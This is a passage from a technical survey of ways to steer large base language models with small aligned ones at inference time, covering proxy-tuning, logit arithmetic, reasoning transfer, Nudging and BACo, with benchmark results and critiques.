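| Line break | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Adding the small models' difference in logits multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small aligned model's probability to the small base model's, before the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In case 1, post-training multiplied the probability of both cities by 1.8 and that of the line break by 0.2. Applying these ratios to the large base model gives weights of 0.81 for Canberra, 0.27 for Sydney and 0.08 for the line break. These sum to 1.16, so Canberra's probability is 0.81/1.16 = 0.70. The small aligned model still prefers Sydney, but the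 combination gets the answer right because post-training only taught the small model to answer the question, which left the large model's preference for Canberra over Sydney unchanged.

In case 2, post-training also made the small model more confident in its mistake, halving Canberra's probability and multiplying Sydney's by 2.67. The combination therefore makes Sydney more likely than Canberra, although the large base model gave Canberra three times Sydney's probability. Setting α to 0.5 would make Canberra more likely again, at 0.43 against 0.33, but would leave the line break at 0.24, because α scales the useful and harmful parts of the change together.

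### What the method assumes

For the formula to reproduce a large aligned model exactly at α = 1, the following must hold for every text x and next token y, where L and S stand for the large and small models:

log π_L,aligned(y|x) − log π_L,base(y|x) = log π_S,aligned(y|x) − log π_S,base(y|x) + c(x)

The constant c(x) can depend on the text but not on the token. The two base models can differ in their predictions about any fact, as long as post-training changes the odds between any two tokens by the same factor at both sizes.

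Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula using the same training objective as DeRa, with the base model as the reference. If models of both sizes solved that objective exactly, with the same reward and β, the difference between the aligned and base models' log-probabilities for a complete answer would be the same at both sizes, apart from a constant for each prompt.

The match does not extend to single tokens, because the value of a token depends on how well the model can continue from it. For example, suppose that exp(r/β) is 10 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and that a solution can start with a derivation or a guess. Guesses are right 10% of the time at both sizes, while derivations are right 80% of the time in the large model but only 10% in the small one. The average of exp(r/β) after a derivation is then 8.2 in the large model and 1.9 in the small one, and after a guess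 it is 1.9 in both. Ideal training would therefore multiply the large model's odds of starting with a derivation by 4.3 and leave the small model's odds unchanged. The small pair's difference would not include this shift toward derivations, which is the most useful thing the large model could learn.

The three models must also share a vocabulary, because the formula adds logits entry by entry and each entry must represent the same token in every model. The small pair can come from another model family if its vocabulary matches. Some later methods avoid this requirement by mapping similar tokens to each other or by working with bytes.

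### Proxy-tuning with Llama 2

Liu, Han and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter (7B) base and chat versions of Llama 2 to steer the 13B and 70B base models, a method called proxy-tuning. They tested the steered models on open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and lists of hateful statements that a model should refuse to continue (ToxiGen). On average, proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the performance gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88.1% at 70B.

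The table gives the 70B results. The last two columns show how much of the gap to the 70B chat model the method closed, measured first from the 70B base model and then from the 7B chat model.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed from 70B base | Gap closed from 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% | 70% |
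| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% | – |
| ToxiGen, toxic output | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | – |

The high average partly reflects a low starting point, because the base models struggled to address the questions at all. The gain over running the 7B chat model alone was much smaller. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, proxy-tuning closed only about 30% of the gap between that model and the 70B chat model. The difference between the 7B chat and base models reflected prompting as well as training, because the chat model received its prompts in a chat format, with an extra instruction on TruthfulQA to be honest and harmless, while both base models received plain text.

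On open TruthfulQA questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and was almost as informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge and that steering its output may preserve more of it. Truthfulness rose as α increased from 0.2 to 2, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

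The method also transferred training on a single task. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on trivia questions or on GSM8K and used the difference between the tuned and base versions to steer the 70B base model. The steered model scored 62.7% on trivia, compared with 63.1% for a 70B model fine-tuned directly. On GSM8K it scored 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for direct fine-tuning and 40.6% for the fine-tuned 7B model. Over 99.7% of the steered model's GSM8K answers used the unusual marker that the training data placed before each result, so the difference can make very unlikely tokens likely.

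The method was less successful on programming. The expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on large amounts of code. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 65.7% | 42.8% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 70.7% | 50.6% |
| 70B, directly tuned | 89.2% | 67.6% |

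In three of the four comparisons, adding the larger base model made the small code model worse. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. But the directly tuned 70B model did much better than the 7B one, so a large model can benefit from this training. The difference between the tuned and untuned small models did not capture what the large model would have learned.

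### Separating the scale of pretraining from the scale of fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula for both up-scaling, which adds a small pair's difference to a large base model (as in proxy-tuning), and down-scaling, which adds a large pair's difference to a small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone with the large aligned model could run it directly, but comparing the two shows which abilities depend on the scale of pretraining and which on the scale of post-training.

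The experiments covered three model families: Llama 1 (with its fine-tuned version, Vicuna), Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large ones had between 33 and 180 billion. The prompts were 256 single-turn requests from a dialogue dataset and 256 questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

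Larger pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while larger fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the accuracy gain between the small fine-tuned model and the large one, which supports the idea that factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. But the helpfulness result counts against the method's assumption that the difference is the same at every size. If it were, replacing a small pair's difference with a large pair's would change nothing.

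The accuracy measurements are uncertain. People and GPT-4 each judged 100 answers, roughly half of which had factual errors, and agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Up-scaling can also make poor tokens more likely. The large base model's probability for a rare token may be many times the small base model's simply because the small model estimates the probabilities of rare tokens badly. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring this ratio for tokens outside the small aligned model's top 95% of probability. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer but rose to 0.352 with a stricter 90% cut-off, so the filter had no clear benefit.

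### Copying reasoning training

Newer work uses the formula to transfer the long, self-correcting reasoning that reinforcement learning encourages. Training a small model this way takes relatively little compute, and several groups argue that such training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explicitly propose that the resulting changes in probability are "largely model-size invariant". They took Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from their base models and added the differences to the 32B base model.

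| Source of the difference | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average gap closed, six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32B base model) | 68.6% | 3.3% | – |
| 1.5B pair | 73.7% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 7B pair | 79.0% | 16.4% | 63% |
| 14B pair | 80.7% | 18.3% | 85% |
| 32B model after reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 27.6% | 100% |

The 27% is recalculated from the accuracies because the published figure for one test does not match them. If the difference did not depend on size, all three pairs would work equally well. Part of the 1.5B pair's weakness may come from a mismatch between its training prompt and the test prompt, but the 7B pair also did clearly worse than the 14B pair. Ouyang and colleagues found that transfer was better when the differences from various sizes pointed in more similar directions. Relative to what direct training achieved, the 7B pair also helped the 14B base model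 more than the 32B one. They suggest that a large gap in ability hinders transfer.

The other main evidence for this view is that, at 7B, 14B and 32B, the base model's first choice matched the token chosen by the trained model more than 95% of the time. This shows that training changed few choices at each size, but it does not test whether those changes were the same across sizes.

On some tests, the combination again did only modestly better than the small trained model. That 14B model, after reinforcement learning, scored 78.2% on MATH-500 and 14.4% on AIME 2024 without the 32B model's help. But the combination's solutions remained usefully varied. When Ouyang and colleagues drew several solutions per problem, the combination solved at least as many problems as the directly trained 32B model on all six tests.

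Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, transferred a larger change. Their 1.5B model had learned long reasoning from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. On six tests of mathematics, science and code, it averaged 33% and the 32B base model averaged 35%. Combining them raised the average to about 43%, which closed 30% of the gap between the base model and a 32B model trained on the same kind of solutions. On AIME 2024, the combination scored 22.5% with the 1.5B pair and 35.8% with a 7B pair. The comparison omits the 7B model's own score, so the 32B model's contribution is unclear.

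Some failures occur when the small pair encourages a habit that the large model cannot use well. In one geometry problem, the combined model set up the equations correctly but did not produce the idea needed to finish. It repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens and then guessed. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing α when the text starts to repeat.

The kind of training may matter as much as the size of the models. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) trained a 2B vision-language model on spatial questions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They added half of each difference to a 7B model that scored 62.7%. The difference from reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.3%, while the one from supervised fine-tuning left it at 62.5%. This doesn't show that only reinforcement learning transfers, because supervised fine-tuning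 of the 7B model itself raised its score only to 63.4%, so there was almost no improvement to copy.

Xiao and colleagues also steered 32B and 72B models with three 7B reasoning models. The 32B model improved on most mathematics tests, but the 72B model's results ranged from 1.9 percentage points lower to 3.9 higher across five tests. On MMMU, a test that requires broad knowledge, the 32B model scored 0.4 points lower with all three 7B models. A difference can help a large model even when it hardly improves the small one. OpenVLThinker, one of the 7B models, scored only 25.3% on MathVision, barely above the model it was trained from, yet its difference raised the 32B model from 38.4% to 40.8%.

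Studies of tasks other than reasoning confirm that the difference can be transferred, but they don't show that the transfer is exact. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that adding the difference between the 1B instruct and base versions of OLMo 2 to Llama-3.1-8B improved the larger model, and that the combination also beat the small instruct model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the formula to stop a model from drawing on information from after a chosen date, because that information would spoil a test of its forecasts. It states that the formula can recover the desired model exactly only if the required change is linear in the logits. As an alternative, it blocks the tokens on which the two small models differ most.

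The latest methods use the copied difference as a training signal, so generation no longer requires the small models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 7B reasoning model writes its own solutions, and each token is scored by the log-ratio of its probabilities under a 1.5B model after and before training. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, this gave better results than reinforcement learning on the 7B model itself. This shows that a small model's difference can be useful to a larger model, but not that the larger model would have learned the same difference. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares differences produced by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and model scaling. It concludes that transfer depends on whether the training was directed at the task, what subtracting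 the reference model filters out, and how compatible the difference is with the receiving model.

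## The view that post-training changes only a few positions

Proxy-tuning adjusts the large base model's probabilities at every position. If post-training changes the model's choice at only a few positions, most of these adjustments are unnecessary. In Nudging, a switching method, the base model writes most of the answer alone, and a small aligned model adds a word wherever post-training would have made a difference.

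### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view started as a claim about training data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when answering people. If the hypothesis is correct, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a strong base model into a good assistant.

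"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared one style. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% of those with Google's Bard. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52 times as many examples. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%, although this test covered only ten conversations.

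The 43% includes ties, and people clearly preferred GPT-4 in the rest, so the result is weaker than it first looks. It also doesn't show which positions in a text post-training changes, since training on 1,000 examples could still change the probabilities at every position. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on several kinds of evidence that may be unrelated: that a model can be adapted with few examples, by updating few parameters, or by changing only the prompt. It adds that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, which has helped critics challenge it.

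### Comparing two models position by position

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

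*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the measurement with newer training, on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. It compares a base model with two further-trained versions, one using supervised fine-tuning and the other using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train reasoning.

| Position | Llama-2-7B chat (2023) | Supervised fine-tuning (2026) | GRPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
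| Unshifted | 77.7% | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Marginal | 14.5% | 15.6% | 4.7% |
| Shifted | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.2% |

Lin and colleagues found that most of the shifted tokens affected style or safety. These included openings such as "Thank" and "Hello", connecting words such as "However", the "1" that starts a numbered list, and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that carried factual content were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices matched the aligned model's for "Chihuahua" and for most details of its size. The two models' predictions also became more similar later in an answer. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranked, on average, higher than fifth among the base model's predictions.

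If a base model mainly lacks the right style, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt containing general instructions and three carefully styled examples. GPT models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version. The Llama-2-70B base model also scored higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), but the Llama-2-7B base model scored lower (4.33 to 4.47). Lin and colleagues caution that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and use as interactive agents.

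The position-by-position figures can easily make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model is always given the aligned model's preceding text, including words the base model would not have generated. The figures therefore show that the base model can continue an aligned answer, but not that it can produce one on its own. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens, and changing the first of them could change the rest of the answer.

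Rankings also don't show how much probability each model gives a token. In the invented summer trip example, both models rank Hawaii first, so the position counts as unshifted, even though post-training roughly halved the number of different tokens in ten draws. A measure based on the top-ranked token suits greedy decoding, but it can miss much of the loss of variety when a model samples its answers.

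### How Nudging works

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used these findings to avoid post-training a large model. Without a large aligned model for comparison, they used the base model's uncertainty to predict where an aligned version would differ. To test this signal, they compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's first choice was outside the base model's top three, the same cut-off Lin and colleagues used for shifted positions.

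On GSM8K school math problems, Llama-2-70B and its chat version chose different tokens over 90% of the time when the base model's top-1 probability was below 0.1. Flagging every position where this probability was below 0.5 caught more than 80% of alignment-related positions but only 11% of all positions.

Fei and colleagues then checked whether a small aligned model could replace a large one. At alignment-related positions, the large model's top-ranked token was among the small model's top three 58–88% of the time for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, depending on the dataset, but only 38–47% of the time for OLMo.

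Nudging generates an answer as follows:

1. The base model reads the prompt and the answer so far. The program compares its top-1 probability with a threshold, γ.
2. If the probability is at least γ, the base model adds its most likely token, and the process returns to step 1.
3. If the probability is below γ, the small aligned model, or nudging model, reads the same text in its own chat format and writes up to 16 more tokens.
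4. If the nudging model ends the answer within those tokens, the program keeps all of them and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the first word, and the process returns to step 1.

The lookahead in step 3 determines when to stop, because a base model left alone often finishes an answer and then invents another question. Keeping a whole word instead of a token prevents the base model from extending a token into a different word. When the nudging model supplied only "Sure", Llama 2 tended to add "ly" and begin with "Surely", which usually made the answer worse. Whole words also let models with different vocabularies work together, which proxy-tuning's formula does not allow.

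In one example, the question was how many students missed the cut if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team and 26 got called back. Llama-2-70B immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. With Llama-2-13B-chat as the nudging model, the answer opened with "Sure, I'd", and a later nudge added "So, let's". The base model then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

The base model's uncertainty determines when the nudging model takes over, but does not affect which word the nudging model chooses. BACo, which aims to recover variety, can use the same signal in the opposite way, with the base model writing where its own uncertainty is high.

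### Results on standard tests

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, with up to 1,000 questions from each. All models used greedy decoding, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The nudging models were Llama-2-7B-chat and the aligned versions of Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-1B. The table gives average accuracy.

| Large base model | Large base alone | Small aligned alone | Nudging | Large aligned |
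|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The gain over the base model alone is hard to interpret, because base models often fail these tests by answering in the wrong format. For mathematics, only the last number in each response was graded, so a base model could solve a problem correctly, add another question and be marked wrong. Gemma-2-27B's score of only 6.7% on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic. The small aligned models are a better baseline, and Nudging beat them by 9.5 to 15.4 percentage points.

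Nudging's advantage over two of the large aligned models depends heavily on a few tests. In one, the model must determine whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. The large aligned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Gemma-2-27B's aligned version scored 11.3% and Nudging scored 42.7%, both below the score of about 50% expected from guessing. In another test, the model must give the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model scored 6.7% and the small aligned model scored 4.7%, but Nudging, which combines them, scored 86.0%, compared with 82.0% for the large aligned model.

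Without these two symbolic tests, Llama-2-70B-chat moves ahead of Nudging (61.6% to 60.0%), and the large aligned Gemma model's lead over Nudging grows from 4.1 points to 9.0. Nudging still leads for OLMo, but only because of one set of arithmetic problems, on which it scored 71.1% and the large aligned model scored 32.8%.

The nudging model usually wrote about 10% of the tokens. For Gemma 2, Fei and colleagues report that replacing 5% of the base model's tokens recovered 93% of the large aligned model's performance, measured as a ratio of scores. The 2-billion-parameter aligned model alone reached 75% by the same measure. Most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "Here" and "1.", while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning.

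If the nudging model only supplies style, a larger one should add little, but a larger base model should help considerably. This held in experiments with Gemma 2 on three benchmarks, where the smallest aligned model worked about as well as the larger ones and accuracy rose substantially with the size of the base model.

Results from other model families complicate this explanation. The table shows what happened when different aligned models nudged Gemma-2-27B.

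| Nudging model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, aligned | 43.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, aligned | 74.6% | 66.8% |

The choice of nudging model hardly affected general knowledge, but it changed the mathematics score by more than 30 points. The smallest of the three nudging models was also the best at mathematics. Either the few words it supplied contained some of the reasoning as well as the style, or the base model could more easily continue from words written by a model in the same family.

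Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with a three-example prompt from Lin and colleagues' work. On open-ended requests, the prompt did about as well, scoring 4.39 out of 5 with Llama 2 and 4.45 with Gemma 2, compared with 4.24 and 4.41 for Nudging. But on the 11 benchmarks, it scored more than ten points lower than Nudging with both models. OLMo averaged 16.2% with the prompt, partly because it refused harmless questions, and 40.8% with Nudging. A fixed set of examples seems to be enough to produce a conversational style, but guidance while the model is writing helps more when a task has a correct answer.

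### Comparison with averaging and proxy-tuning

A smaller experiment compared Nudging with two methods that combine the models' probabilities at every position. It used up to 200 questions from each of the 11 benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the large base and small aligned models | 48.0% | 65.9% | 36.9% |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2% | 61.2% | 36.3% |
| Nudging | 58.0% | 70.9% | 42.0% |

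Nudging had the highest average in all three families, and Fei and colleagues suggest that choosing between models at each token may work better than combining their distributions. However, the other methods ran with restricted information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing between models. Averaging used only each model's five most likely tokens. Proxy-tuning used only tokens that appeared in the top 100 of all three models, although its formula uses the full vocabulary. This restriction may be especially harmful where post-training makes an unlikely token likely, since the base models may not rank that token in their top 100.

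The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With Gemma 2, proxy-tuning beat Nudging on all three mathematics tests, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K to Nudging's 76.5%. But it scored only 25.3% on the last-letter puzzles, where Nudging scored 86.0%. Without the last-letter and coin-flip tests, Nudging's lead over averaging in this family shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.2.

A fairer comparison would give every method the full distributions and tune its settings on separate questions. Fei and colleagues chose a threshold of γ = 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other families because these values gave the best results. The choice probably matters little, since Nudging performed similarly for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 on the three benchmarks they checked.

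### Difficult instructions and newer models

Nudging can interrupt a base model that is partly succeeding. One prompt asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Llama-2-70B alone produced a repetitive list, but many of its words started with Y. With Nudging, it wrote "You are a helpful assistant", which repeats a line from the prompt. OLMo-7B was uncertain at every position, so the small aligned model wrote the whole answer and also failed. Fei and colleagues conclude that the method may not work for unusual or complex instructions when either model lacks the necessary skill.

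Nudging gained little once the small model had learned more than style. Llama 3's developers used post-training to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as conversation. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.3% alone but 68.5% when nudging Llama-3-70B, a base model almost nine times larger. The large aligned model scored 82.8%. On MMLU, the combination scored 66.2%, slightly above the small model's 64.9% but well below the large aligned model's 78.4%. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on alignment implied.

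An independent study, *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), reached similar results with other recent models. It used aligned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to nudge base models with 8 or 9 billion. The table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions.

| Nudging model | Base model | Base alone | Nudging | Base model's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 58% | 87% |
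| Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 59% | 87% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 27% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 67% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 66% | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 54% | 86% |

Every combination beat the base model alone but fell at least 19 points short of the aligned version. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, even with only 100 questions. The difference between nudging models is large too. Qwen3 also did not improve base models from its own family on any of the study's six benchmarks.

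Gan and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower when the nudging model wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. They suggest that a small aligned model may perform poorly at the same positions as the base model, and that its mistakes then create further uncertainty and more nudges. When they stopped nudging after the nudging model had written 15% of an answer, accuracy fell in all four combinations they tested. Accuracy for the pair of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B dropped from 67% to 58%, although its average nudging rate was only about 10%. This may be because a few early nudges could quickly exceed the limit, as Lin and colleagues found larger differences at the start of an answer.

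BlendIn, Gan and colleagues' alternative, combines switching with mixing. It uses the base model alone when that model's top-1 probability is at least 0.4. Otherwise, it averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and chooses the most likely token. Gan and colleagues report improvements over Nudging of up to 50%, but that figure reflects a rise from 10% to 15% on 100 safety prompts. In the full test, BlendIn and Nudging both scored 90% for the same pair of models, so the 100-prompt result is unreliable. Across three full datasets, BlendIn improved on Nudging by at most two percentage points and made no difference on GSM8K.

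Nudging also assumes that the base model is uncertain wherever it needs guidance. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, argue that this assumption can fail for models with specialised training, which may write harmful content with high confidence. When they applied Nudging to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model that was already instruction-tuned, the share of insecure code fell only from 18% to 17%.

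## Switching to the base model to recover variety

Nudging treats the base model's uncertainty as a sign that it needs help, but a model can also be uncertain because many continuations are good. Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo) therefore lets the base model write at uncertain positions. Wang and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wanted answers more varied than the aligned model's and better than the base model's, with a threshold that users could adjust to balance variety against quality.

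### How BACo writes an answer

BACo can be written as an average of the two models' probabilities in which one model has all the weight:

p = w · p_base + (1 − w) · p_aligned, with w = 0 or 1

The router sets w. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The aligned model samples the first token.
2. At each later position, the program checks whether the previous token completed a word. If it did, the router picks a model. If not, the model that began the word continues.
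3. The chosen model samples the next token.
4. If that token is the end-of-text marker, the program checks the aligned model's most likely token. The answer ends only if that is the marker too. Otherwise the chosen model samples again with the marker excluded.

The aligned model starts the answer because the two models disagree most over the first few tokens. As in Nudging, the models switch only between words, which prevents malformed words. A model that takes over in the middle of unfamiliar text may end the answer too soon. The stopping rule is meant to prevent this, but some answers still stop early.

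Wang and colleagues normally sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p cut-off of 0.9. In the invented summer trip example, the aligned model gives Hawaii a probability of 0.90. That alone meets the cut-off, so the aligned model would name Hawaii every time. The base model would lose the line break but keep Hawaii, Maine and Utah, with rescaled probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Ten of its answers would name 2.9 different places on average. The cut-off removes many of the base model's mistakes, but it also removes some of the variety the aligned model still has.

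### Rules for choosing a model

Two of the basic routers use the base model's uncertainty. BACo-P picks the base model when its top-1 probability is below γ, and BACo-H picks it when its entropy is above γ. Two others use the aligned model's first choice for the next token. BACo-PUNC picks the aligned model when that choice is punctuation or formatting, such as a line break, and BACo-FC does so when it is a function word, such as "and" or "if". These rules draw on Lin and colleagues' finding that base and aligned models often disagree about style and formatting.

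Routers can also be combined. BACo-P-PUNC applies the punctuation rule first and uses the base model's top-1 probability if that rule does not apply. The table compares it with Nudging and BACo-P at three invented positions, with γ = 0.5 for all three methods.

| What comes next | Base model's top-1 probability | Nudging | BACo-P | BACo-P-PUNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A destination | 0.40 | Aligned | Base | Base |
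| "of" after "because" | 0.95 | Base | Aligned | Aligned |
| A full stop, which is the aligned model's first choice | 0.45 | Aligned | Base | Aligned |

The punctuation rule probably helps because a base model often goes off topic at the end of a sentence or line. For example, when asked to name one reputed job, Llama-3-8B drifted from its answers into invented exam questions. If the aligned model writes the full stops and line breaks, it controls more of the points where the text could go off topic.

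Lowering γ gradually shifts the text from the base model's style to the aligned model's. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, using BACo-P with greedy decoding. At γ = 1, where the base model writes nearly everything, the story is 46 tokens long, and Mary and Spot go to the park and play with a ball. At γ = 0.3, it is 85 tokens long, and Lily walks a golden retriever called Max and joins a man playing with a ball. At γ = 0.1, it is 150 tokens long, and the girl is Sarah, who had rescued Max from a shelter. This last story is about as long and detailed as the aligned model's own but has a different plot.

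The developers also tried a router called BACo-Judge, which asks another language model to make the choice after showing it 11 worked examples. One example contrasts "The capital of France is", which has only one good continuation, with "One UFC fighter is", which has many. BACo-Judge did worse than the simple rules and took far more computation, because it needed a judgement at every step. Its Coverage on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many valid answers, was 0.278, compared with 0.415 for BACo-P, 0.446 for BACo-H-PUNC and 0.474 for BACo-P-PUNC. Choosing between the models at random also did well.

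The main text and the appendix describe the best router, BACo-P-PUNC, differently. In the main text, the aligned model writes punctuation, and uncertainty determines which model writes everything else. In the appendix, the base model writes whenever its sampled token is not punctuation or formatting, or when its top-1 probability is below γ. Under that rule, the base model would write every ordinary word regardless of γ, which would affect only punctuation and formatting. The descriptions of BACo-P-FC also conflict. In the main text, the aligned model writes function words, but in the appendix the base model does.

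The results fit the main-text version of BACo-P-PUNC better than the appendix version. On all three datasets, the base model's share of the text started high in each answer and then fell. The main-text rule, which depends on uncertainty, would produce that pattern as the base model became more confident. The appendix rule, which gives the base model every ordinary word, would keep its share roughly constant. It would also make it hard to explain why BACo-P-PUNC's answers were polished and close in style to the aligned model's.

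### From 13 metrics to two scores

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on NoveltyBench, on open-ended requests from WildChat, and on Narrative-Discourse, a set of film synopses that a model must continue. They sampled ten answers per prompt and measured diversity with 11 metrics. The lexical metrics count distinct word sequences or measure how much the wording of the answers overlaps. The semantic metrics include distances between embeddings, the number of clusters when answers are grouped by meaning, and semantic entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over such clusters.

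The two measures of quality were the score from a reward model and perplexity under the aligned model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the text is more predictable under the aligned model. Each pairing of a diversity metric with a quality metric gives a graph on which varying a method's temperature or threshold traces a curve.

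Coverage is the area under that curve after rescaling both axes, counting only points that fall between 0 and 1 on each. On the quality axis, 0 is the base model's score at temperature 1 and 1 is the aligned model's. On the diversity axis, 0 is the aligned model's score at temperature 1 and 1 is the highest possible score.

In the pilot figures for Llama-3-8B, for example, with ten as the maximum number of clusters, the base model (reward 1.28, 8.13 clusters) is at (0, 0.75) and the aligned model (reward 7.62, 2.58 clusters) is at (1, 0). A method that reached a reward of 5 with 6.5 clusters would be at (0.59, 0.53). The area under the lines joining these three points is 0.48, compared with 0.37 under a straight line between the two models.

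Dominance measures how much of the global Pareto frontier each method accounts for. This frontier consists of every setting, from any method, that no other setting beats on both diversity and quality. A method's Dominance is the harmonic mean of its shares of the frontier's length along the two axes. A method can have high Coverage and low Dominance if it does fairly well everywhere but is rarely the best.

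Dominance therefore depends on which other methods are compared. On NoveltyBench, BACo's Dominance is 39.9% when only its best router is compared with the baselines. When all its routers are included, their combined Dominance is 47.9%, and BACo-P-PUNC's is only 14.3%. Coverage is easier to compare between experiments, but the way the program closes a curve at the edges of the square can affect it. The base model's Coverage is 0.142 for both lexical and semantic diversity on NoveltyBench, and zero for both on WildChat. Such different measures would probably not agree so closely if they all reflected how varied the text was.

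### Results against the two models and Nudging

Averaged over the three datasets, BACo had the highest Coverage but not the highest Dominance.

| Method | Coverage | Dominance | Dominance, lexical metrics | Dominance, semantic metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Aligned model | 0.186 | 39.0% | 49.0% | 29.2% |
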